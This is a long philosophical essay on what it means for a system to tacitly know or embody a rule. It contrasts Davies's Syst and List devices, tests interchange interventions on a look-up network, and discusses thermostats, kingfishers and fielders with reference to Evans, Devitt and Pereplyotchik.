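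A mechanism draws on some information if it uses any procedure that involves that information. A failed alignment rules out only one procedure, and only in the places where the researchers looked and with the maps they allowed. Harding's test of Use comes closer to testing whether a mechanism draws on information about number, because it removes that information from an activation without assuming a particular algorithm. It would mislead the researchers in the same way if they applied it only at *to*. But if they applied it at every word of *the keys to the cabinet* and left other properties intact, either result would be informative. If the network still preferred *are* to *is* as strongly as before, that would be good evidence that the subject's number had played no part in the choice.

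## Common causes and the difference between a rule and a look-up table

We can ask whether a network has one general rule of agreement or a separate arrangement for each verb. Gareth Evans had already raised this question about human speakers, and in 1981 he proposed that they tacitly know a rule only if a single state helps to cause their responses in all the cases the rule covers.

### A language with a hundred sentences

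Evans worked with an invented language that has ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. If *a* stands for John and *F* applies to bald people, *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald.

One theory of meaning for this language is a list of 100 statements, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has ten rules for the names, ten for the predicates, and the combining principle that a sentence is true if its predicate applies to whatever its name stands for. The two theories agree on the meaning of every sentence, so we can't find out which one speakers know by asking them what the sentences mean.

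Evans looked for the difference between knowing a list and knowing rules in the causes of what speakers do. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains that Evans credited speakers with dispositions in a "full-blooded" sense, meaning that an underlying state produces the behaviour. Speakers who tacitly know the list have 100 such states, while those who tacitly know the rules have 20. Two of these 20 states help to cause the response to any given sentence, and each state helps to cause the responses to ten sentences.

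How people learn and lose a language can be evidence about the number of states. Suppose a learner hears *F* with all ten names and the other nine predicates only with *a*. These 19 sentences contain every word of the language, so a learner who forms a state for each word should understand the other 81 sentences on first hearing, while one who forms a state for each sentence should understand none of them. Similarly, speakers who lose the state for *a* lose ten sentences at once, and 19 in total if they also lose the state for *F*. Speakers with a state for each sentence would lose sentences one at a time.

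Evans did not think that these states were beliefs in the ordinary sense. To show why, Wright gives the example of a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. Avoiding the food is all the rat can do with its supposed belief that the food is poisonous. A person with that belief could keep the food away from the family, take small daily doses to build up resistance, or eat just enough to fall ill and escape an obligation. A speaker's state for *a* is limited like the rat's, since it only helps the speaker understand sentences that contain *a*.

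Wright doubted that evidence about learning and loss gives us any reason to prefer the rules. We could keep the list of 100 statements and add a claim about causes, for example that one neural state helps the speaker understand every sentence with *a* in it. The list would then fit the evidence without any rule about what *a* stands for, but it would predict less. If *a* comes to stand for somebody else, the list and its causal claims lead us to expect that ten sentences will change their meanings together, while the rules also let us work out what each of the ten will mean.

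Wright also pointed out that Evans's speaker has only 20 states, but there are 21 rules if we count the principle for combining words, which has no corresponding state. We could avoid the mismatch by building the principle into the predicates, so that the rule for *F* becomes "a sentence that couples *F* with a name is true if the thing named is bald". According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), Martin Davies used patterns of revision to distinguish these two ways of writing the rules. For example, suppose speakers began to use coupling to deny things, so that *Fa* meant that John is not bald. Speakers with a separate principle could adjust all 100 sentences by changing it, while those who had built it into the predicates would have to change ten rules.

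### Syst and List

In 1987 Davies developed Evans's suggestion into an account that Heal (1994) considered the best available. On this account, the causal explanation of each response has to match the way the rules determine the answer. If the derivations of two answers use the same rule, the two responses must have a common cause, which is one inner state or component that helps to produce both.

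Davies also saw that a pattern of loss can wrongly suggest that a speaker has a rule. In *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, a speaker stores all 100 statements in a memory with ten rows and ten columns of cells, and the cells need two kinds of nutrient to survive. One kind flows along the rows, which correspond to names, and the other flows along the columns, which correspond to predicates. If the supply to the row for *a* fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences containing *a*, just like someone who has lost the rule for *a*, even though this speaker never had such a rule. Davies's explanation was that the nutrients are not sensitive to the information in the cells. This becomes clear if *a* comes to stand for somebody else, because the speaker must then rewrite ten cells one by one, and the shared nutrient supply does not help.

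Davies's later example is a pair of devices, Syst and List, that read strings of three letters aloud. There are five possible first letters, five vowels and five last letters, so there are 125 strings, among them BAM and DEN. Syst has 15 rules, one for the sound of each letter in its place, such as the rule that an initial B sounds /b/. List has 125 entries, each consisting of a whole string and its pronunciation. Both devices read every string correctly, but they respond differently to damage and revision:

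| | Syst | List |
|---|---|---|
| Stored items | 15 | 125 |
| Items used to read BAM | 3 | 1 |
| Answers lost with one item | 25 | 1 |
| Changes needed to give B a new sound | 1 | 25 |
| New items needed for a sixth first letter | 1 | 25 |

Syst could also be described as a table, because it pairs 15 letters with 15 sounds. Its entry for B counts as a rule for reading strings because it applies whatever the other two letters are, and so covers 25 strings. Whether a device has a rule therefore depends on how many cases one item covers, and there can be intermediate devices. For example, a reader could store the 25 possible openings (BA, BE and so on) as units and have five separate rules for the last letters. If it lost its entry for BA, it could no longer read five strings, and giving B a new sound would take five changes. This reader has Syst's rules for last letters but not its rules for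 first letters.

List can even show the same pattern of loss as Syst. Any device that reads the strings must have some part that detects whether the first letter is a B. If that part breaks in List, the device fails on 25 strings, although all its entries are intact. So we can't identify a common cause just by counting failures. We also have to ask where the damage was. All 25 strings share the letter B on the page and the sound /b/ in the answer whichever device reads them, and Davies's condition is about what happens between the two.

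*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* raises the possibility of a nutrient story for revision too, and one is easy to invent. Suppose that whenever we rewrite the first sound of one entry in List, a copying mechanism makes the same change in the 24 other entries that begin with the same letter. Revision would then follow exactly the pattern we expect from Syst. But when List read BAM, it would still use only the entry for BAM, and the copying mechanism would do nothing until the next revision. By Davies's condition the device has no rule for B, because the mechanism is a common cause of the changes to the entries but not of the answers. So although the pattern of revision is better evidence than the pattern of loss, it is still only evidence about what causes the answers.

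### A look-up table that passes the swap test

Interchange interventions seem to show more directly what causes the answers. We can write Syst's rules as a causal model with three inner variables, one for each letter, where each variable fixes one sound. We can then test whether this model is a causal abstraction of List.

To do this, we can build List as a small network. Its input units record which letter is in which place, and its middle layer has 125 units, one for each string. The unit for BAM is

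h = ReLU(b + a + m − 2),

where b is 1 if the first letter is B and 0 otherwise, and a and m do the same for the vowel A and the final M. The unit is 1 for BAM and 0 for every other string, since no other string has all three letters. Each unit in the output layer stands for one sound in one place. The unit for an initial /b/ adds up the 25 middle units whose strings begin with B, the unit for the vowel /a/ adds up the 25 whose strings contain A, and so on. When List reads BAM, a single middle unit is active, and it alone determines all three sounds.

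No middle unit stands for the first letter, but we can look for that variable along other directions, as distributed alignment search does. For each of the five first letters, there is a direction in which all 25 of its units rise by equal amounts. We call the space spanned by these five directions the first-letter subspace, and we write P for the operation that keeps only the part of an activation that lies in it. For BAM, this part is 1/25, or 0.04, on each of the 25 B-units and 0 elsewhere, and it is the same for every string that begins with B.

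Now take BAM as the base and DEN as the source, and swap the first-letter part:

h_new = h_BAM − P h_BAM + P h_DEN.

The middle layer changes as follows:

| Middle units | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| BAM | 1 | 0.96 |
| The other 24 B-units | 0 | −0.04 |
| The 25 D-units | 0 | 0.04 |
| The remaining 75 units | 0 | 0 |

The output units add these numbers up:

- initial /b/: 0.96 − 24 × 0.04 = 0
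- initial /d/: 25 × 0.04 = 1
- vowel /a/: 0.96 − 4 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.04 = 1
- vowel /e/: −5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.04 = 0

The sums for the last letter work the same way as those for the vowel, so /m/ stays at 1 and /n/ at 0. List outputs /dam/, as Syst's rules predict for a D followed by AM.

The same thing happens with all 15,625 combinations of a base and a source. The weights that feed the output unit for /b/ are 1 for the B-units and 0 for the others, so they point in the B direction. The first sound of the answer therefore depends only on the part of the activation in the first-letter subspace, and a swap replaces exactly that part. The vowel and the last letter have their own subspaces, where swaps succeed for the same reason. (The three subspaces share one direction, in which all 125 units rise together, but every string has the same value along it, so no swap changes that value.) List passes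 the test with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1 for every variable, although it has none of Syst's rules.

We can make List fail by changing its output layer to output the pronunciation stored in the most active middle unit's entry, instead of adding up the middle units. This version reads all 125 strings as before. After the swap, BAM's unit is at 0.96 and no other unit is above 0.04, so the device outputs /bam/, whereas we would expect /dam/ from Syst's rules. With this subspace, swapping the first letter gives the predicted answer only if the two strings begin with the same letter. For strings chosen at random, this happens one time in five, so the score falls from 1 to 0.2.

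The two versions of List have the same 125 entries and use one entry for each answer. They differ only in how the output layer treats several active units. This never matters when the device reads a string, because only one middle unit is active. The swap created a state that no string produces, with 50 nonzero units, 24 of them negative. The score depended on what the output layer did with that state.

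Non-linear recodings would hide even this difference. Each string switches on its own middle unit, so we can recode those 125 states as triples of first letter, vowel and last letter. If we replace the first letter of BAM with that of DEN and convert back, the unit for DAM comes on, and either version of List looks up DAM and outputs /dam/. This is a small instance of Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted maps. But the version of List that adds up its units passes the test with a linear map, so restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't solve the problem.

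### Testing the rule itself

List can pass because an interchange intervention changes the value of a variable, whereas a rule is a mechanism. In the causal model of Syst, the first sound is a function of the first letter:

first sound = f(first letter).

The function f consists of the five rules for first letters, one per row. Swapping the first letter of BAM for that of DEN changes the input to f but not f itself. The test shows that the right sound comes out for each value of the variable, but not whether one mechanism produces the sound for all 25 strings or 25 mechanisms happen to agree.

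To test the rule, we have to change f. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues describe two operations that do more than fix a variable's value. A soft intervention replaces the variable's mechanism with another function. An interventional edits the existing mechanism, so the new function can depend on the old one. They introduced interventionals to deal with recodings, where changing one coordinate alters several units but leaves other information in those units intact. But changing one row of f, so that an initial B now sounds /d/, also edits a mechanism.

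These edits behave much like ordinary interventions. The order in which we change the rows for B and another letter makes no difference, and if we change the row for B twice, the later change overrides the earlier one. Geiger and colleagues require these two conditions of recoded coordinates. We can therefore treat each row's contents as the value of an extra variable and ask whether changes to it correspond to changes inside the device.

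We can build Syst as a network with one middle unit for each letter in each place, where B's unit feeds the output unit for /b/. If we redirect that connection to /d/, the device reads BAM as /dam/, BEN as /den/, and so on for all 25 strings that start with B, just as the edited model does. In List, the corresponding stored item is the entry for one string. If we change BAM's entry to start with /d/, BAM becomes /dam/ but BEN is still /ben/. No version of f gives that result, because f receives only the first letter, which is the same in both strings. If the match must cover changes to single stored items, the model with 15 rules is an abstraction of Syst but not of List.

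Someone could object that we chose the wrong changes. If we count a simultaneous change to all 25 B-entries as one edit and ignore changes to single entries, List matches the model again. The freedom to choose the map is therefore a problem for mechanisms as well as for states.

One reply is to look at how the device changes when it learns. Ordinary training adjusts a connection in proportion to the error in the output and to the activity of the unit where the connection starts. Suppose we correct List once, so that BAM begins with /d/. Only BAM's unit is active, so the correction changes only that entry. If we make the same correction to a version of Syst in which only the five first-letter units feed the first sound, it changes the connections from B's unit and so alters all 25 strings that begin with B.

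The pattern matches the rules less closely in a version of Syst where every middle unit can feed every sound. BAM activates three units, so the correction spreads across B, A and M. A correction large enough to fix BAM moves the output for BAN, which shares two letters with BAM, two thirds as far, and the output for BEN, which shares one, one third as far. In List neither of these outputs moves, so training can still distinguish the two devices.

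A defender of the original test could also reply that the first-letter subspace is already a common cause. All 25 strings that begin with B have the same first-letter part, and we can control the first sound of every answer by changing that part. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a good causal explanation identifies something we could manipulate, and the shared part seems to qualify. We also defined a common cause as one inner state or component, and the defender can say that part of an activation is a state.

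But List doesn't need the shared part to read BAM. Twenty-four of the 25 units involved are at 0 when it reads BAM, and the projection P puts 0.04 on them only because the rest of the activation has −0.04 there to cancel it. We could delete those 24 units and List would still read BAM correctly. The edit to BAM's entry also counts against the defender. After the edit, BAM and BEN still have the same first-letter part, yet they begin with different sounds. So each sound depended on the string's own entry even before the edit.

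The defender is right that the shared part carries the information that the first letter is B, and that replacing this part changes the first sound. This supports a claim about the value of a variable, such as "the subject is plural" in the case of agreement. The rule that an initial B sounds /b/ is a different claim, and no item in List states it for more than one string.

The defender has a stronger case when a network spreads information over many units that are each active for many inputs. In a language model, for example, a direction across several hundred units might record whether the subject is singular or plural. No unit belongs to one sentence or one verb, so a connection that reads this direction can affect the choice between *is* and *are*, *has* and *have*, and *rusts* and *rust*. If changing the connection shifts all these choices together, the model has something like Syst's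 rule. If each verb shifts on its own, the model is closer to List. The same activation swaps could succeed in both cases, so researchers would need to edit the model's weights to tell them apart.

### Representing, embodying and conforming to a rule

Syst's network has a connection for each rule but no statement of any rule. We can compare it with a third reader, which keeps the sentence "An initial B sounds /b/" in a file, finds it each time it meets a B, and does what it says. All three readers pronounce the 125 strings alike, so all three conform to the rule for B. Philosophers use two further terms to describe how they differ:

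- A device **embodies** a rule if some part of the way it is built carries out the rule in every case the rule covers. Syst embodies the rule for B in one connection.
- A device **represents** a rule, in the strict sense, if it stores a statement of the rule that it can consult. Only the reader with the file does this.

Much of the early dispute about Chomsky's claim was over representation in this strict sense. Stabler (1983), in *How are grammars represented?*, noted that people often answered doubts about mental grammars by pointing out that a computer could have a grammar in its memory that governs how it uses a language. Stabler accepted this but argued that nobody had shown that humans are such devices. In his view, the evidence from comprehension, from the formal properties of the rules and from how children acquire language does not support the idea that a grammar governs us as a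 program governs a computer.

Pereplyotchik explains the distinction behind this argument. A theory could specify the function a device computes, the program by which it computes that function, and which of the program's instructions the device stores and consults. A personal computer keeps its programs in memory, so a theory of it can specify all three. A circuit wired for one task has a program only in the sense that its parts carry out the steps.

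A device's products may conform to rules that play no part in making them. Michael Devitt argued this in a chapter of Barber's collection *Epistemology of Language* (2003), where he drew the same distinction between structure rules and processing rules as in *Ignorance of Language*. One of his examples is a machine that derives formulas in logic. Formation rules determine which strings of symbols are properly built formulas, and transformation rules let the machine derive some formulas from others, such as "q" from "if p then q" and "p". Everything the machine derives satisfies the formation rules, but the machine uses the transformation rules to derive it.

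Another of Devitt's examples is the dance a bee does on returning to the hive to indicate where food is. The angle between the bee's waggling run and the vertical equals the angle, measured at the hive, between the direction of the food and the point on the horizon below the sun. Scientists worked out this rule long before they had any idea how the bee follows it. Devitt thought it an open question whether the bee represents those angles. He held that, at a minimum, the bee's processing "respects" the structure rule, meaning that it produces dances that fit the rule, mistakes aside.

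Devitt applied the same reasoning to speakers. A speaker's competence must respect the grammar of the language, because producing sentences that fit the grammar is what makes it competence in that language. It does not follow that the speaker embodies the grammar, let alone represents it. A speaker may still embody the rules, but showing this requires further evidence.

Pereplyotchik connects these terms with Davies's account. He takes a rule to be embodied in a system if a common causal factor mediates all the transitions that fall under the rule. On this reading, Davies's condition requires more than conformity to the rule but less than a stored statement of it. List lacks such a common cause, so it conforms to Syst's rules without embodying them.

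Peacocke's Level 1.5 requires embodiment in roughly this sense. List doesn't meet the requirement, because it produces the right sounds without any state that has the content of Syst's rules. As with the compiled parser, a stored statement of the rules isn't necessary. It isn't sufficient either. If we put the file of rules into List's memory but List never opens it, the device represents the rules but doesn't draw on them. In the reader that does consult the file, the stored sentence "An initial B sounds /b/" is a common cause of 25 answers, so this reader also satisfies Level 1.5.

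Level 1.5 also requires the common cause to have the content of the rule, and a causal pattern alone may not guarantee this. The nutrient that feeds the row for *a* helps to keep ten statements available, but it would do so whatever their content. By contrast, B's connection in Syst leads to the sound the device produces, so changing what it leads to changes the answers accordingly. Someone who accepts Egan's view would still describe this connection's contribution without the notion of content, but they would have to treat the connection and the nutrient differently to predict the results of revision.

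List also draws on information. Its entry for BAM carries the information that BAM is pronounced /bam/, which helps to explain why List gives that pronunciation. At Level 1.5, then, Syst and List differ in the information they draw on, which is 15 general facts about letters for Syst and 125 facts about strings for List. This is the same kind of difference as the one between the four-rule and eight-rule grammars.

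Pereplyotchik compares embodied rules with beliefs to answer the worry that a connection may be too simple to have a content such as "an initial B sounds /b/". Suppose we learned that someone's belief that red strawberries are ripe consisted only of a disposition to move from "this strawberry is red" to "this strawberry is ripe", and vice versa. Pereplyotchik thinks we would still count the belief as real, because we could still use it to explain and predict what the person does. He treats rules of grammar similarly. When people read a sentence that opens with *Have the sick soldiers*, the parser takes *the sick soldiers* as the subject because its standing principles are that an auxiliary verb at the start introduces a question and that the next noun phrase is its subject. These principles can be dispositions of the parser to move from one analysis to the next.

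The comparison doesn't make embodied rules into beliefs, and Barrios's *Knowledge of Grammar and Concept Possession* gives a good reason not to require beliefs. Barrios considers the principle of grammar that explains why *John likes himself* is acceptable and *John's mother likes himself* is not. Linguists state this principle using the technical notion of c-command, a relation between positions in a sentence's tree diagram. Barrios argues that believing the principle would require having that concept, and that people have a concept only if they can use it in more than one area of thought. Ordinary speakers can't do this with c-command. Children with Williams syndrome, who typically score between 50 and 70 on general intelligence tests, still judge sentences with reflexives such as *himself* accurately. Barrios concludes that we can attribute such contents only to mechanisms within the speaker,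 which is compatible with Level 1.5.

It remains unclear how closely the parts of a mechanism must correspond to the rules. Wright compared speakers with birds that find their way home from unfamiliar places. To explain how the birds do this, we would first write a program that turns what a bird can sense into a direction to fly, and then ask how the bird's physical states embody the program. Wright saw no reason to expect one state for each rule, and he thought philosophers had yet to explain what it is for a system to embody information.

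Neural networks show why Wright was correct not to require a separate state for each rule. Suppose we rotate the middle layer of Syst, as in the "and" network's 20-degree rotation, so that all 15 rules share the same 15 units. No unit then belongs to the rule for B alone, and changing a single weight may affect strings without a B. But we can still make an initial B sound /d/ by changing the connections along B's direction, which alters several weights at once. This changes the 25 answers that fall under the rule and leaves the other 100 unchanged.

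## Thermostats, calculators and kingfishers

In Syst, the rule that an initial B sounds /b/ is only a connection that makes one unit active when another is. If that is enough for a device to draw on a rule, many household objects may draw on rules too. Philosophers who raise this worry often use the thermostat as an example, and it passes every test described so far.

### A thermostat set to 19 °C

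An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that shrink by different amounts in the cold, which makes the strip bend. Suppose its tip moves 0.1 millimetres for every degree below 25 °C and, once it has moved more than 0.6 millimetres, closes a switch that turns on the heating. The heating then comes on whenever the room is below 19 °C.

Written as a causal model, the rule "if below 19, heat" has three variables:

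- T, the temperature of the room
- B, which is "yes" if T is below 19 and "no" otherwise
- H, the heating, which is on if B is "yes" and off if B is "no"

We align B with the strip and read any movement of more than 0.6 millimetres as "yes". At 16, 18, 20 and 22 °C the tip moves 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 millimetres, so the strip has the right value each time. For an interchange intervention, we keep the room at one temperature and use tweezers to hold the strip where it would be at another. Four temperatures give 16 combinations:

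| Temperature of the room | Strip held as at 16 °C | Strip held as at 18 °C | Strip held as at 20 °C | Strip held as at 22 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 °C | on | on | off | off |
| 18 °C | on | on | off | off |
| 20 °C | on | on | off | off |
| 22 °C | on | on | off | off |

The model predicts all 16 results, because H depends only on B, and the strip's position determines B. In eight cases, the heating does the opposite of what it would have done without the tweezers. The interchange intervention accuracy is 1 without rotating or recoding anything, so the result can't be due to a contrived alignment map.

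The strip also meets Harding's three conditions for representing that the room is below 19 °C. If the four temperatures are equally common, we start with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the room is below 19 °C, and the strip's position removes all of it. The thermostat uses this information, since the heating comes on at the wrong times if we move the strip at random. The strip can also be wrong. If we hold a match to it in a room at 16 °C, it straightens and the heating goes off. If we then push the strip back by hand, the heating comes on again, so the mistake was in the strip and not further along.

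The thermostat also meets Davies's condition. The same strip and switch determine whether it heats at every temperature, including those nobody has tried. Revision works as it did in Syst. If we move the switch so that it closes at 0.4 millimetres, the rule becomes "if below 21, heat", and this single change alters the response to every temperature from 19 up to 21. The bend of the strip corresponds to the variable and the position of the switch to its mechanism, so the thermostat has a common cause for its rule as well as for the values of B.

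So either thermostats draw on information in Peacocke's sense, or the tests leave out something that matters. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* points out that it would be a kind of joke to praise a person's mastery of the laws of gravity when they fall over, because falling over isn't behaviour and so leaves the supposed knowledge with nothing to explain. We can dismiss a falling stone for the same reason, but not a thermostat, which somebody built to turn on the heating in the cold.

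### Devitt's calculator, kingfisher and fielder

Devitt used three other examples in *Ignorance of Language* to argue that rules can govern what a system does even when nothing in the system represents them. Pereplyotchik discusses all three and accepts most of what Devitt says about them, but asks in each case what the system does represent.

A mechanical calculator can add by turning wheels with ten notches each. To add 14 to 28, it turns the units wheel four notches, from 8 past 9 to 2. As the wheel passes 9, a tooth on it pushes the tens wheel forward by one, and the result is 42. If we file off the tooth, the calculator gives 32, although it still adds 14 to 21 correctly. The tooth is a common cause of every carry from the units to the tens. Devitt would say that the calculator's engineer built in the rules, and that the calculator may operate on representations of numbers but contains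 no representation of the rules. He allows us to say that the calculator embodies arithmetical information, but he denies that it knows anything, because a calculator isn't the kind of thing that can know. He also warns that we can't infer that a calculator embodies a rule just because it behaves as if it did. Pereplyotchik agrees and uses Davies's condition to say when a calculator does embody a rule. It embodies a rule for adding 1 if one component takes it from 7 + 1 to 8, from 8 + 1 to 9, and so on.

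The kingfisher catches fish by diving at them from the air. Light bends as it leaves the water, so the fish isn't where it appears to be. If φ is the angle between the vertical and the bird's line of sight, and θ is the corresponding angle under water, then

μ = sin φ ÷ sin θ,

where μ is about 1.33 for water and air. For a line of sight at 45 degrees, θ is about 32 degrees. Suppose the fish is 30 centimetres down. A bird that followed its line of sight would be 30 centimetres beyond the point where it entered the water by the time it reached that depth, but the fish is only about 19 centimetres beyond that point. The bird would miss by 11 centimetres.

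Devitt thinks it absurd to suppose that the kingfisher represents the value of μ and the equation and works out θ from them. In his view, nature built the correction into the bird as an engineer builds addition into a calculator. Pereplyotchik finds the supposition less absurd if it is about a mechanism inside the bird and not the bird itself, but he sees no grounds for it. He describes two simpler possibilities. A mechanism could represent the angle the bird sees and go straight to a representation of the true angle, and would then embody the rule about refraction. Alternatively, activity in the visual part of the brain could drive the muscles directly, as in a reflex, and the bird would only behave as if it represented angles. Pereplyotchik leaves the choice to empirical research. The choice matters for our question because the bird draws on information about refraction if its mechanism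 takes it from one angle to the other, but arguably on none if it has only the reflex.

The fielder running to catch a ball has a more surprising rule. The psychologists McLeod and Dienes reported in 1996 that skilled fielders run at a speed that keeps the tangent of their angle of gaze growing at a constant rate. The tangent is the height of the ball divided by its distance along the ground. To see why this works, imagine a ball that stays in the air for four seconds and lands 60 metres away. If we ignore air resistance, three fielders who stand still will see the tangent change like this:

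| Seconds after the hit | Fielder at 50 metres | Fielder at 60 metres | Fielder at 70 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The tangent grows by a third every second for the fielder at 60 metres, who is in the right place. It grows faster and faster for the fielder at 50 metres, who has to run back, and more and more slowly for the one at 70 metres, who has to run in. A fielder who runs so that the growth stays constant ends up where the ball lands. The rule works whatever the strength of gravity, so a fielder who follows it doesn't draw on information about gravity, even though a physicist needs that information to predict the flight of the ball.

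Devitt says that fielders surely don't represent this rule and apply it to a series of representations of their angle of gaze. Pereplyotchik agrees that the rule is more likely to be embodied, but he asks whether some mechanism in the fielder's brain represents the rate of growth of the tangent, or the quantities that determine it. He thinks the answer depends on whether the visual system connects directly to the areas that control movement, and whether the mechanism is flexible and serves other tasks.

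### Content at both ends

Heal worried that Davies's account of tacit knowledge would apply to systems that could not know anything. Robins, in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*, reports that Peacocke, and Davies in work with Tony Stone, answered by restricting tacit knowledge to representational systems. In Davies's version, the transitions must run between states that already represent something. This excludes falling stones and Pereplyotchik's example of a billiard table's bumper, which pushes the ball back although nothing before or after the collision represents anything.

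It is less clear that the restriction excludes the thermostat. Its input is a room's temperature and its output is an electric current, and neither represents anything. But we credited a language model's state with the content "the subject is plural" partly because a subject's number is a property of the model's input, and being below 19 °C is also a property of the thermostat's input. The remaining difference is that English speakers have settled which verb is right, whatever a network does. But the owner of the house has similarly settled when the heating should come on, so we would need a reason to count the speakers' conventions and not the owner's wishes.

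The restriction is also easy to get around. If we replaced the metal strip with a device that reads a digital thermometer, the input would be a numeral, which does represent a temperature. The thermostat would then satisfy the restriction, although it would follow the same rule as before. The restriction may also exclude cases that Peacocke's notion ought to cover. Listeners who grew up with English can tell the sounds of *r* and *l* apart, which many who grew up with Japanese find difficult. The mechanism that sorts the sounds presumably draws on information about English, but it starts from vibrations in the air, which have no content. If transitions must start from states with content, the transitions that first produce such states never qualify.

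### Memory and the combination of rules

Devitt also suggested that understanding language may be much more like a reflex than linguists suppose. A hearer's processor, in his view, could respond to a word as an adjective without representing it as one. He took the Sphex wasp as his model of rigid behaviour. The wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to its burrow, checks inside and then drags the cricket in. If somebody moves the cricket during the check, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and checks again, and it will do this any number of times. (Pereplyotchik notes that the popular account of the wasp may not be quite accurate, but it shows what a reflex would be like.)

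Pereplyotchik replies that there is no single way to respond to an adjective. In *the wall is red*, the adjective attaches to the verb phrase. In *Red, she painted it!*, it stands at the front, and the hearer has to work out where it belongs. What the hearer does with the word depends on earlier words, which are no longer there to respond to, so something in the hearer must have kept a record of them. He makes the same point about uncles. We can't recognise a man as an uncle just by looking at him, because we have to remember that he has a brother or sister with a child. On the basis of such cases, Pereplyotchik lists six conditions that states must meet if we are to explain behaviour by calling them representations. The basic thermostat meets three of them:

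1. The states change as the surroundings change. (Yes.)
2. The events that give rise to them can be spread out over time. (No, because the strip responds only to the present temperature.)
3. The same stimulus can lead to different states on different occasions. (No.)
4. Different stimuli can lead to the same state. (Yes, as 16 and 18 °C do.)
5. The states can misrepresent the stimulus. (Yes, with a match.)
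6. The states produce behaviour together and not one by one. (No, because there is only one strip.)

Simple changes would make the thermostat meet the other three conditions. Many thermostats come on at one temperature and go off at a slightly higher one, so that the heating does not keep switching on and off. If ours comes on below 19 °C and goes off above 21 °C, then at 20 °C the heating is on while the room is warming up and off while it is cooling down. The device now stores one bit about the past. If we add a clock that lowers the setting at night, the heating depends on both the strip and the clock. The six conditions therefore rank devices by flexibility but do not separate minds from household equipment. That ranking may be all Pereplyotchik needs, since a parser has to keep track of far more than one bit.

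If the conditions were requirements for drawing on information, they would also exclude too much. The two machines that judged the distance of a football had no memory, and each applied one formula to the current pair of pictures, yet they clearly drew on different information. Pereplyotchik applies his conditions only to the temporary states that represent the structure of a sentence, not to the standing rules of a grammar. For agreement, the conditions are reasonable for the state that records that *keys* is plural, because the record has to last through the words *to the cabinet*.

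One could also read condition 6 as requiring a device to have several rules that combine. This would fit Evans's speakers, who use two states for each sentence. The calculator passes, because it combines adding digits with carrying. The thermostat fails, and so does a kingfisher whose only rule is a correction for refraction. But a child who had learned only that an initial B sounds /b/ would also fail. If the child then learned the sound of A, the child would gain tacit knowledge of both rules, although the way the child handled B had not changed.

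### Where a function comes from

Another way to exclude thermostats is to look at history. The philosophers who worry about Swampman do this when they tie a state's content to its function. Fred Dretske emphasised learning, in which a state comes to control movement because of what it indicates. Karen Neander relied mainly on natural selection, and Nicholas Shea accepts both. A kingfisher's mechanism has its function because birds that corrected for refraction caught more fish, and a fielder's has its function because of practice. A thermostat's strip has only the function its makers gave it, so its content is no more its own than a road sign's is.

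This view handles the simplest devices well, and trained networks still count as drawing on information. It is harder to apply to programs. The CYK and Earley parsers are ideal illustrations of Level 1.5, since we know exactly which rules they use, but they get their functions from programmers, just as the thermostat gets its function from a manufacturer. If we exclude functions that come from designers, the parsers no longer count as drawing on a grammar, but if we include them, the thermostat counts as drawing on information too.

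The condition about history is also separate from the difference between Syst and List. It helps determine whether a state has content, but not whether a mechanism has a general rule. Suppose that a network learned all 125 strings by heart, with one unit for each, because its training rewarded only correct pronunciation. Its 125 entries would have their functions from learning, as Dretske and Shea require, but it would still have 25 separate entries for B instead of a rule.

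### Success on new cases

Geiger and colleagues' reservations about new cases, such as the child who fails with arrows, suggest a condition closer to what a rule is. They cite Shea's 2007 argument that we may call a state a representation only if it plays a pivotal role in the system's success on new cases, and they consider this restriction sensible when we want to predict behaviour on an open-ended task.

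They also give some evidence that the condition is useful. After finding the variables that a language model used to decide whether a price lay between two numbers, researchers changed the currency, for example to Turkish lira. Results of this kind show that states located by linear methods can help predict how well a model will do on such variations. Roughly, the model is right when it has matched the new question to a procedure it already has.

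Syst meets this condition and List does not, just as only Evans's learner with a state for each word could understand new sentences on first hearing. The thermostat also meets it. We tested it at four temperatures, and it will respond correctly at 17.3 °C or −5 °C for the same reason it did at those four.

A device can draw on information without succeeding on new cases. People who say *children* draw on the information that it is the plural of *child*, which does not help them with any other word. List draws on its entry for BAM in the same way. Requiring success on new cases is reasonable if the information is supposed to be general, as it is for subject-verb agreement. A network that draws on the agreement rule should also succeed with nouns that were not in its training data, and it should do so because of the state that the researchers identified.

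### Beliefs and isolated states

A different reaction is that the thermostat has no tacit knowledge because it has no beliefs for such knowledge to connect with. Stephen Stich and Evans stressed that beliefs are integrated with one another. Wright's contrast between the rat and the person with a belief about poison illustrates this. The thermostat's strip has one effect, and the thermostat can't use the strip to work out, say, whether the pipes will freeze.

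Integration is a good test for belief, but the states that linguists attribute to speakers fail it too. Pereplyotchik lists lack of integration as a mark of what he calls subpersonal states, the states of a mechanism inside a person. He adds that such states are never conscious, never expressed in speech and not made up of concepts. Requiring integration for tacit knowledge would exclude Chomsky's speakers as well as the thermostat.

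The requirement also wouldn't separate tacit knowledge from conformity. Syst and List are equally isolated, since neither can do anything with its stored items except read strings aloud, but Syst has the rule for B and List does not. A rule can also be integrated and make no difference to the behaviour in question. A student of linguistics who learns the principle that excludes *John's mother likes himself* comes to believe it, can use it in an examination and can argue about it with friends. But the student already rejected the sentence before learning the principle, and may go on rejecting it for the same reasons. In that case the belief is fully integrated but doesn't produce the judgement. Tacit knowledge depends only on whether a state produces the behaviour that fits the rule, not on whether the state is integrated.

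### Accepting the thermostat

Every condition either lets in some thermostat or excludes something that belongs, so we may wonder whether to keep thermostats out at all. Daniel Dennett accepted them. He held that a state's content depends on its function in the larger system, and that as we add sensors and abilities to a thermostat, there is no particular point at which it stops being a mere mechanism and starts having real representations. The basic thermostat has very little content, and what it has is vague. With different wiring, the same strip could control a fan or an oven, and nothing in the strip itself is about rooms. Each new connection narrows what the thermostat's states could be about.

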